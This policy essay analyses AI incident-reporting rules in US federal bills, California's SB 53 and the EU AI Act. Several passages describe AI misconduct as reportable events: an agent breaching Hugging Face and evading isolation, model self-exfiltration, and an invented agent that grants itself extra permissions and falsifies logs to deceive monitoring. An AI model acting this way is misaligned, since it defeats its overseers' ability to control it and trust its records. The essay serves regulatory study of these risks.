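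In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer, a critic of broad AI regulation, warned that the proposed reports could lead to lawsuits and that a policy with this effect would be unlikely to succeed. He preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argued that taking part in monitoring, learning from incidents and making improvements would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably.

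That answer works only for a company that acted on what it learned. If a company reports a fault and then leaves it in place, it has documented its own negligence. Companies will know this when they decide whether to file, so their decision will depend heavily on whether the law lets plaintiffs use the reports. NAIAC's safe harbour might have reduced this problem, as the protection for pilots does in aviation.

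The Trump administration took up a related idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. As Gailmard and colleagues describe it, the plan directed the government to promote the capacity to respond to AI incidents, partly by adding AI to existing cybersecurity procedures. It also recommended a centre where critical infrastructure operators would share information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues called this a positive first step that stopped short of adverse event reporting. Operators could use the centre to warn each other about attacks, but a patient harmed by a chatbot's answer would have no reason to contact it.

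In 2026, NIST was still examining how to document AI incidents. At a NIST workshop that year, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) explained why AI incidents are hard to understand. A model's behaviour depends on the data and setting in which it runs, it can fail at many points in its life cycle, and observers often cannot tell the cause from what they see. DARPA had earlier placed CERT at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

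### The federal proposals of 2026

Several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, changed the debate in 2026. Members of Congress began to draft binding requirements, though they disagreed about what companies should have to report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a 25 June bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. These reports could arrive before anyone was harmed, but they would describe what a model can do rather than something that happened, so the bill would not create an adverse event system.

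The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, comes closer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Department of Commerce and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The shutdown power goes well beyond the reporting pilot that NAIAC recommended in November 2023, which would only have collected information.

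The bill's coverage is narrow. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under a literal reading, a new model could not meet the revenue test in its first year on the market. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and systems that nobody outside the company can use. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast reports these facts, which suggest that OpenAI would not have had to report the breach that prompted the bill.

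Some exclusion of this kind is sensible, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and having to report every success would overwhelm the department. Excluding only tests that affect nobody outside the company would have avoided this problem while still requiring the breach to be reported.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a broader frontier AI oversight bill that covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding duties in those areas. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework for AI legislation had included incident reporting, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according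 to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Some lawmakers would rather examine models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. The bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a covered model for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. It responds to an arrangement in an executive order of 2 June under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access. Such reviews could catch some dangers sooner than incident reports would, but they have the limits of any test before release.

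Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers covered by the bill would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. This would give the government a second source of information, which matters because a company that wants to hide a problem controls most of the evidence.

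The draft sets a much higher threshold for government action than for reporting. Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on this scale. Most reports under the draft would therefore inform officials without giving them the power to halt a model.

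The White House relied on agreements and instructions. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but do not include a duty to report incidents. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further in October after Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models in testing. The task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

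The task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for telling federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. A day later NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued voluntary guidance on how to prepare for and handle incidents. Oddly, companies heard that they must report before anyone had settled how. The announcement can still influence companies that want good relations with the White House, but it does not define an incident or set a penalty for failing to report one, and a later administration could drop it.

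| Proposal | Incident reporting? | Binding? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | A study of voluntary reporting | No duty on companies | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| House bill of 25 June 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, not incidents | Would bind if enacted | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, within 15 days | Would bind if enacted | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
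| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Would bind if enacted | Sponsors are revising it |
| American AI Security Act | No, reviews before release | Would bind if enacted | In two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, for major safety incidents | Would bind if enacted | Early private draft |
| White House accord | Not among its reported terms | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Yes | Worded as an obligation, without a statute | Officials are designing the process |

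### The California Report

California moved faster. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three senior academics and policy experts to help the state develop an approach to generative AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill but makes adverse event reporting one of its eight principles.

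Bommasani and colleagues argue that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious harm, so as more people use AI models, governments need to learn what happens in practice. Developers tell the public little about this. In a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency, they averaged 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release, the lowest of any area, compared with 47 per cent for disclosing risks.

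Another reason is that existing authorities may already have the power to deal with many of the risks that reports reveal, in which case the state does not need a special regulator for AI. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of the FDA and the national road safety agency, which can act against unsafe products whether or not they contain AI. If reports reveal a harm that no authority can address, legislators know where a new law is needed. This makes reporting attractive to people who disagree about regulation, because the state can learn about the risks before committing to any other policy.

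When several models share a flaw, someone has to pass the finder's warning to every affected developer and deployer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the infrastructure for doing this could also carry information about adverse events.

They advise legislators to decide on their goals before choosing a threshold for who must report. Computing power is easy to measure and identifies the developers of the largest models, but the number of users may be a better guide to how many people a fault could harm. Either threshold can become outdated, so legislators should be able to change the number or replace the measure.

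The report shows how the idea spread, but it is not independent support for it, because NAIAC, Stanford and California drew on some of the same experts. Ho was a senior adviser to the report, and Gailmard and Drew Spence, who wrote the Stanford case for reporting with him, belonged to its writing group. Twenty-four named reviewers commented on a draft, which offers some protection against a small group's blind spots.

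California's legislature cited the working group in the findings that open SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This requirement covers a defined category of severe events, which is much narrower than the range of harms Bommasani and colleagues wanted to understand. Anthropic's draft federal bill in turn borrows language from California's recent AI laws.

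### One federal system or several state ones

Now that a state has a reporting duty, Congress has to decide whether a federal law should replace it. The US Constitution allows federal law to override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Some members of Congress have wanted to preempt state laws before creating any federal duty. A major 2025 budget bill originally included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Congress removed the ban before passing the bill.

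The best reason for a single system is that one office would see every report and could spot a fault shared by several companies' models. A federal office could also receive classified information and coordinate a response with the military or intelligence agencies, which Cal OES is poorly placed to do. The federal office would probably also have more experts. Gailmard and colleagues point out that federal agencies are short of staff and money, but that the states are worse off and most legislatures have no technical advisers.

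Companies would also avoid having to follow several sets of definitions, deadlines and forms. New York's frontier AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour state action, agree that states should harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Lieu asked industry to choose between federal rules and rules from 50 states.

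The case for state reporting rules begins with California's binding duty, which has no federal equivalent. If Congress removed state duties before a federal system was working, companies might not have to report to anyone in the meantime. States can also try different rules and learn which ones produce useful reports, while a mistake in a single federal law would apply everywhere until Congress corrected it. Scattered reports may also be less of a problem than they seem, because many of the leading developers are in California, where one state office could already receive a large share of the most important reports.

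Federal preemption could set a ceiling, which would prevent states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which would let them go further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have preempted state rules for three years. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on incident reporting.

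Opinion in the House has since moved towards a federal floor that states could exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which the FRONTIER Act would keep state laws that protect people more and override those that protect them less. No revised bill had appeared a week later. Lieu accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules, but has said he would reject a federal ceiling. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that also sets a floor.

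A federal floor creates a problem particular to incident reporting, because it is not always clear which of two laws protects people more. A state might require reports within a day but only after a death, while federal law might allow two weeks but include near misses. A court could not easily decide which law was more protective overall. Congress could avoid the question by requiring courts to compare the laws one element at a time. The shorter deadline and the wider definition would then both apply, and companies would have to follow a combination of rules that no legislature had designed.

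The arguments for a single recipient are strong, but Congress need not abolish state duties to act on them. It could create a common form and have the federal office share reports with the states, or require states to send their reports to the federal office. Companies would fill in one form, and the federal office would still see every report. Keeping state duties would probably add only a modest amount of work if they cover only severe events, since there should be few of those to report. Losing them now would be more serious, because the federal alternative is still only a set of bills.

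The November elections do not make quick federal action likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain, despite interest in both parties. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress.

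## Which events must be reported

The definition of a reportable event largely determines what an authority will learn. California and the European Union have definitions in force, and New York's is due to take effect in January under the RAISE Act. California lists four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. The EU uses a broader definition of harm, but its legislators wrote it for AI products rather than the models inside them.

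### California's four critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, all of which involve a frontier model:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from secure storage), results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
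3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft of model weights or a loss of control must be reported if it leads to even one injury, serious or not. These categories are narrow because the theft or loss of control must cause the injury. The Legislature left "loss of control" out of its list of definitions, so the phrase could cover a chatbot that breaks its developer's rules in a single conversation, or only a model that its developer can no longer stop.

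A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
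- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks that come from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from combining the model with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

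These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose a faulty chatbot gave 60 people dangerous medical advice in 60 separate conversations, and all of them fell seriously ill. There would be more than 50 victims, but a regulator would struggle to call the conversations a single incident. Bad medical advice is also not on the list of model behaviors that an event must involve to qualify.

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, amendments meant to address opposition narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change fits poorly with the Legislature's stated purpose for reporting, which was to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The theft of a model's weights creates such a risk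 on the day it happens, but SB 53 does not require the developer to report it until someone is hurt.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. For frontier models, this is normally the developer.

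The European Commission (2025) explains in its July 2025 guidelines which models belong to this class. The Act presumes that a model belongs if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that a model above the EU threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate models below it. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence does not exempt a provider from the duty. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

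The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to their health;
- a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU rules that exist to protect fundamental rights;
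- serious harm to property or the environment.

These criteria differ greatly from California's. A single death or serious illness is enough to qualify, however the model contributed to it. If a European had spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a current frontier model's answer, the developer would have a strong reason to report the case once it learned of it. Under SB 53, the same illness would probably not count, because it affected only one person and involved no obvious loss of control.

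The item on fundamental rights is broader still because, unlike the other three, it does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, it covers any breach of a law protecting those rights, including a chatbot's disclosure of one user's personal details. The AI Office probably does not want a report of every such breach, and a court might well read a threshold of seriousness into the text.

### A definition written for systems and applied to models

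Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunction "of an AI system". In the Act, a model is a component that people use to build a system. For example, a language-learning app that runs on the model GPT-4 is a system.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, traces the problem to the Act's history. The original proposal covered only systems with a specific intended purpose. Legislators added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but did not adapt the existing definition of a serious incident, on which those rules rely.

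Part of the mismatch is easy to fix. Read strictly, Article 3(49) would never apply to a model on its own, and the duty in Article 55 would cover very little. The European Commission therefore announced in its guidelines that the AI Office will apply the same four outcomes to any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model. This reading is sensible, because legislators are very unlikely to have intended a duty that nobody could breach.

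The choice of outcomes is harder to fix. The four outcomes suit a product with a known purpose, such as diagnostic software, where the main worry is injury or damage. Frontier models raise other worries too, such as theft of the weights, help with weapons, or an agent that escapes its developer's limits. The list covers these events only if they lead to one of the four outcomes.

In the rules for systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, according to Herbosch, so a break-in that copied a company's data without damaging equipment might not count as serious harm to property. California avoided this question by defining property as "tangible or intangible".

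The EU definition is both too narrow and too broad for its new purpose. The Act describes a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread "at scale across the value chain". A theft of model weights may create such a risk without causing any listed harm, while a single illness is reportable even if it provides no evidence about risks on that scale. The breadth helps anyone who wants to learn about ordinary harm to users, but it probably results more from borrowing the definition than from a decision by legislators.

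Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty that uses the same definition. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) does not cover the Article 55 duty on models, so its examples do not establish how the definition applies to frontier developers. One event can trigger both duties. If a high-risk medical system built on a frontier model contributed to a patient's death, the system's provider might have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

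### How serious cybersecurity breaches came in

The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters. Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks and to keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Commission reasoned that a serious breach bears on both of these duties, so the AI Office needs to know about it even if no one has been hurt.

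The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Under Measure 9.3, companies that sign the Code must report when their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to any of these events. The Code specifies that harm to health may be mental or physical. It also lowers the standard of proof, which brings the duty closer to adverse event reporting. A company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the event.

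It is less clear whether a breach must be reported when the model is the attacker. The phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" most naturally suggests an attack on the model. Herbosch argues for a wider reading on two grounds. First, the guidelines mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights, so the model can evidently be responsible for a breach. Second, the Code lists large-scale cyberattacks carried out with a model's help among the systemic risks that developers must address, and its only test is whether the model's involvement led to a breach.

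The argument from the Code is the stronger of the two. The wording of Measure 9.3 is not limited to breaches of the developer's own security, so it would cover an agent that broke into a third party's network. The example of a model copying out its own weights does not establish that an attack on another company counts, because that model has breached its developer's security.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it, the Code is voluntary, and the EU's courts could disagree with both. A developer could also argue that a breach without any of the four outcomes is not a serious incident, whatever Measure 9.3 provides, because under the Code's glossary a definition in Article 3 of the Act prevails over any competing interpretation of the same term. That argument would be hard to reconcile with a signatory's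 explicit commitment to report such breaches, and the Commission's guidelines contradict it, but no EU court appears to have settled the point.

Neither document defines "serious" for a breach, which adds to the uncertainty. Herbosch takes some indicators of seriousness from the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, including how many agents were involved and that they got around measures meant to isolate them. If a single agent briefly reached an outside server, its developer would have little guidance.

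### Models that nobody has released

California's definition covers models whether or not they have been released. The training threshold includes any later fine-tuning, and the official reporting form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins a training run intended to pass the threshold, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A model that causes an incident before passing the threshold might therefore not yet qualify as a frontier model.

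Release matters much more in the EU. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 3 defines general-purpose models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the Act would not cover a laboratory incident involving such a model.

The European Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, which say that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Developers must assess risk throughout that lifecycle, and the Code's commitment on incidents also covers the "entire model lifecycle". According to Herbosch, some lawyers reconcile the texts by arguing that a developer preparing a model for the EU market must comply from the start, but that the authorities cannot enforce the rules until the model launches.

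The guidelines also cover some versions that a company does not release. The Commission treats everything the provider later develops from the same large training run as a single model. If a company releases one version and uses a more capable one internally, both may therefore be the same model under the Act. If so, an incident involving the internal version would be reportable.

This reasoning fails if the company trained the internal model separately and never intends to sell it. The model's lifecycle then does not lead to a release, so the company has a good argument that the Act does not apply. Herbosch suggests extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial impact within the EU, but doubts whether the Act supports this reading. This gap matters because companies may use their most capable models internally for some time before releasing them.

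### Four invented cases

Suppose a frontier developer with models on the EU market faces four events in one year. A thief copies the weights of its best model from a server, and nobody has been hurt so far. A man dies by suicide after months of long conversations with its chatbot about his despair. An agent doing routine programming work inside the company gives itself extra permissions and falsifies its activity log to hide this from the monitoring software. A user asks for step-by-step help in making a pathogen more infectious, and a filter blocks the request.

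The third column of the table applies the wording of Article 3(49) to models. The fourth column adds serious cybersecurity breaches and the Code's standard of reasonable suspicion.

| Invented case | SB 53 | EU AI Act by its wording | EU AI Act with the guidelines and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No, unless the theft later leads to an injury | Probably not, because "property" appears to mean physical objects | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
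| Suicide after long chatbot use | Probably not, since there is one death and no clear loss of control | Yes, if the model led to the death, even indirectly | Yes, if the developer finds or reasonably suspects a causal link |
| Agent deceives the monitoring | Possibly, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No, without one of the four outcomes | Only if it also amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
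| Dangerous request blocked | No | No | No separate report, though the developer may have to mention it elsewhere |

The developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office but not to Cal OES. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve something the model does, and here a human stole the weights. The theft therefore doesn't qualify, even though the law includes intangible property and the weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion. The answer could change if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, because it would then have evaded its developer's control. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a developer that still has the original has lost any property.

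If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the theft would become reportable in California. But the developer might never find out, because the thief would be running the copy on someone else's machines.

The suicide is a difficult case because its cause is unclear. The man may have been ill for years, and the conversations may have harmed him, helped him or made no difference. Under the Code, the developer needs a reasonable suspicion that the conversations contributed to his death, but it doesn't need to settle the question before reporting. A log in which the chatbot encouraged him to die would surely be enough, while one in which it repeatedly gave him a crisis line probably would not. Many real conversations would fall somewhere between the two.

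Under California's SB 53, the man's death could count as a reportable incident only if it resulted from a loss of control. A lawyer for his family might argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's instructions. The developer would reply that it could have switched the chatbot off at any time. The developer's reading fits the rest of SB 53 better, since the Legislature was concerned with catastrophes, but the text does not exclude the family's reading.

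The deceptive agent is the one case in which California's rules may go further than the EU's. The agent deceived its own developer during ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception does not apply. It would not apply even if the deception had happened during a test of programming skill. The developer must therefore report the incident if the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers could disagree about this in good faith. One might see an agent taking a shortcut to finish its task, which would not require a report, while another might see a model learning to escape supervision, which would.

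The EU has no category for such deception, and deception does not by itself trigger a report under Measure 9.3. The European Commission does describe evading oversight as a form of deception in the Code's glossary, and it includes loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. The agent that gave itself extra permissions arguably breached the company's security, but whether the breach was serious would depend on what the permissions allowed it to do.

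Both laws leave out the blocked request because no harm followed. It may not even count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A filter that works as intended arguably prevents such a situation from arising. The argument for calling it a near miss would be stronger if the model had written half of the instructions before the filter stopped it.

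### Harm that has occurred or events that can be observed

California's emphasis on actual harm has advantages. An authority that is told only about deaths, injuries and huge losses receives few reports and has reason to read them all. Developers do not have to explain events that hurt no one. Narrowing the bill this way may also have helped it pass, and a broader duty would have been no use if the bill had failed.

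The main disadvantage of requiring reports only after harm has occurred is that the authority can help prevent a repetition but not the first disaster. Developers are also badly placed to discover harm. A coroner or hospital learns of the death or illness, but may not know which model was involved. By contrast, a developer usually finds out about stolen weights or a falsified log from its own records.

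The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports of certain observable events whether or not harm follows. Its examples include the theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. It objects that three of SB 53's four categories apply only after physical harm has occurred. The objection is slightly too strong, since a purely financial loss of more than $1 billion could also qualify, but it is right about the cases that matter most. For example, if a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would often have no duty to tell California.

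A list of observable events would miss harm that leaves no unusual trace. The man with bromide poisoning had asked an ordinary question and received a plausible answer, and no monitoring system would have flagged the conversation. An authority that wants reports of both stolen weights and poisoned users needs a list of events and a definition of harm. The EU now partly combines the two by covering four harmful outcomes and one kind of event, the serious cybersecurity breach.

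### Fixed lists and developers' judgement

Legislators also have to decide how much judgement to leave to the reporting company. With a fixed list, developers know in advance what they must report, and a failure to report is easier to prove. If the duty depends on a judgement, as it does for the deceptive agent, a company that reports nothing can say that it saw no material increase in risk. An authority would find this hard to disprove without access to the model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers cannot make this particular judgement with confidence, so even a company that wants to comply does not know whether it must report.

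Fixed lists cover only what their drafters thought of. SB 53, for example, applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below that threshold that are more capable than today's best. Developers would not have to report serious incidents with such models, though the California Legislature encourages them to do so.

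California needs a new law to change its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer or a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the state's technology department will recommend each year whether to change the first two, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its task does not include the third. The EU can move faster because the Commission can amend its guidelines without legislation, for example to clarify what a serious breach is. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a company may follow the text of the AI Act instead.

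Legislators can combine the approaches by listing the events they can foresee and adding a general category for anything else the developer considers important to public safety. The Institute for Law & AI proposes such a category for California. It argues that a duty based on the developer's opinion creates little legal uncertainty, because a company knows whether it considers an event important.

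A company can easily avoid the general category by conveniently deciding that an event was unimportant and discouraging staff from writing down any other view. The category would work best with developers who are already inclined to be open. It would do little harm with the rest, provided that they could not use it to avoid reporting events on the fixed list.

### Near misses and the fear of too many reports

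The near miss at Dulles in 1974 is the best argument for reporting events that hurt nobody. If United had been required to report only deaths and injuries, it would not have had to report that its crew descended too early, and the first reportable event would have been the TWA crash. A near miss often reveals the same fault an accident would, while there is still time to correct it.

SB 53 has no category for near misses, although some cases of deception would ordinarily be called near misses. The EU Code covers them only indirectly. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it must also include any related patterns that its monitoring has detected, and the European Commission gives data on near misses as an example. Signatories must also keep a Model Report, a document for the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards. They must update it if near misses involving their own model or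 a similar one have materially undermined their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

This gives the AI Office some information, but it is a poor warning system. A company can take a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and it decides whether its earlier reasoning still holds. If it concludes that nothing important has changed, the AI Office may not learn of the near miss. Herbosch wants the AI Office to clarify whether the reporting duty itself covers near misses, and argues that it should cover those that indicate a material increase in the model's systemic risk.

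The usual objection to low thresholds, which Gailmard and colleagues share, is that they would flood the authority with reports. This is a serious concern for events like the blocked request for help with a pathogen. If each one counted, a company whose filters stopped 1,000 dangerous requests a day would have to send 365,000 reports a year. The authority could easily miss the important ones, and staff who write hundreds of near-identical reports tend to stop thinking about what they contain.

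Supporters of a wider duty have good replies to the concern about too many reports when the events are rare. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page describes the companies subject to the rules on systemic risk as a "small number of providers", so the AI Office does not have thousands of reporters, as a drug regulator does. Thefts of model weights and models' escapes from a developer's controls should also be uncommon. If they turned out to be frequent, an authority's need to know that would outweigh the burden of reading more reports.

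Developers could report blocked requests as regular totals, broken down by the kind of danger, and file a separate report only when a request got past a safeguard. The Code already has elements of this approach, since signatories may include several similar serious incidents in one report and the level of detail can vary with severity. Totals would also let an authority notice a sudden rise in attempts to misuse models, which no single report would reveal.

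A low threshold can produce too many reports, and it can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that must report every sign of deception it finds has a reason to look less, and a company without good monitoring could comply without reporting anything because it detected nothing. The Institute for Law & AI therefore proposes combining a wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, the developers with the best monitoring would file the most reports and might look the most dangerous.

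## Who must report, how soon and with what information

Suppose a warehouse company builds an AI agent on another firm's frontier model and uses it to direct robots. The agent ignores an instruction to stop, and a robot seriously injures a worker. SB 53 could cover this accident as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and the EU AI Act could cover it as serious harm to a person's health. The two laws place the duty to report on much the same company, but they differ on the deadline, the contents of the report and the penalty for failing to report.

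### The developer's duty

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, meaning the firm that trained the model, to report accidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Some other parts of the law apply only to large frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology defines as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

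California's AI safety statute sets no revenue condition for incident reporting, so a start-up that trains a very large model with investors' money must report incidents even if it has not yet sold anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) instead describes reporting as a duty of large frontier developers.

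The warehouse company has no duty to report the accident under SB 53, even though it happened on the company's premises. The company may have to report the injury to a workplace safety regulator, but that regulator might not ask which AI model was involved.

The EU AI Act also puts the main duty on the developer. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* (ai-act-law.eu) states that the provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The developer therefore has to report even if a customer's use of the model led to the harm. Article 55 does not require deployers to report. If the warehouse system counted as high-risk, its provider would have a separate duty under Article 73.

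SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then comply with the federal standard instead, even if that standard did not require any reports to California. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53.

### What deployers and the public can add

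The warehouse company knows about the injury, the instruction the agent ignored and the other software connected to the agent. It cannot see whether agents at other companies have ignored similar instructions. The developer may be able to check that, but might never hear that anyone was hurt. The worker knows about the injury and has less reason than either company to keep quiet, but probably cannot name the model.

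In California, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act also provides for public reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

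The public can use this route to report only critical safety incidents, and the form must ask why the event qualifies as one. The worker would have to explain that someone lost control of a frontier model and that this caused the injury. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to make it easier for users, companies that build on their models and other third parties to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. Signatories do this by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". The qualifier weakens the provision, because signatories have nothing to tell people about where no such channels exist.

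### The case for combining three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes a system that does not depend on any one group for reports. The government would require certain organisations to report defined events, invite AI companies and professionals to report others voluntarily, and give the public, journalists and watchdogs an easy way to report harm.

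Their main evidence against relying on voluntary reports comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received only 176 reports from the state. Different definitions may explain part of this gap, because the Joint Commission collects only events that lead to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But New York's total was more than 60 times as large, so the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap.

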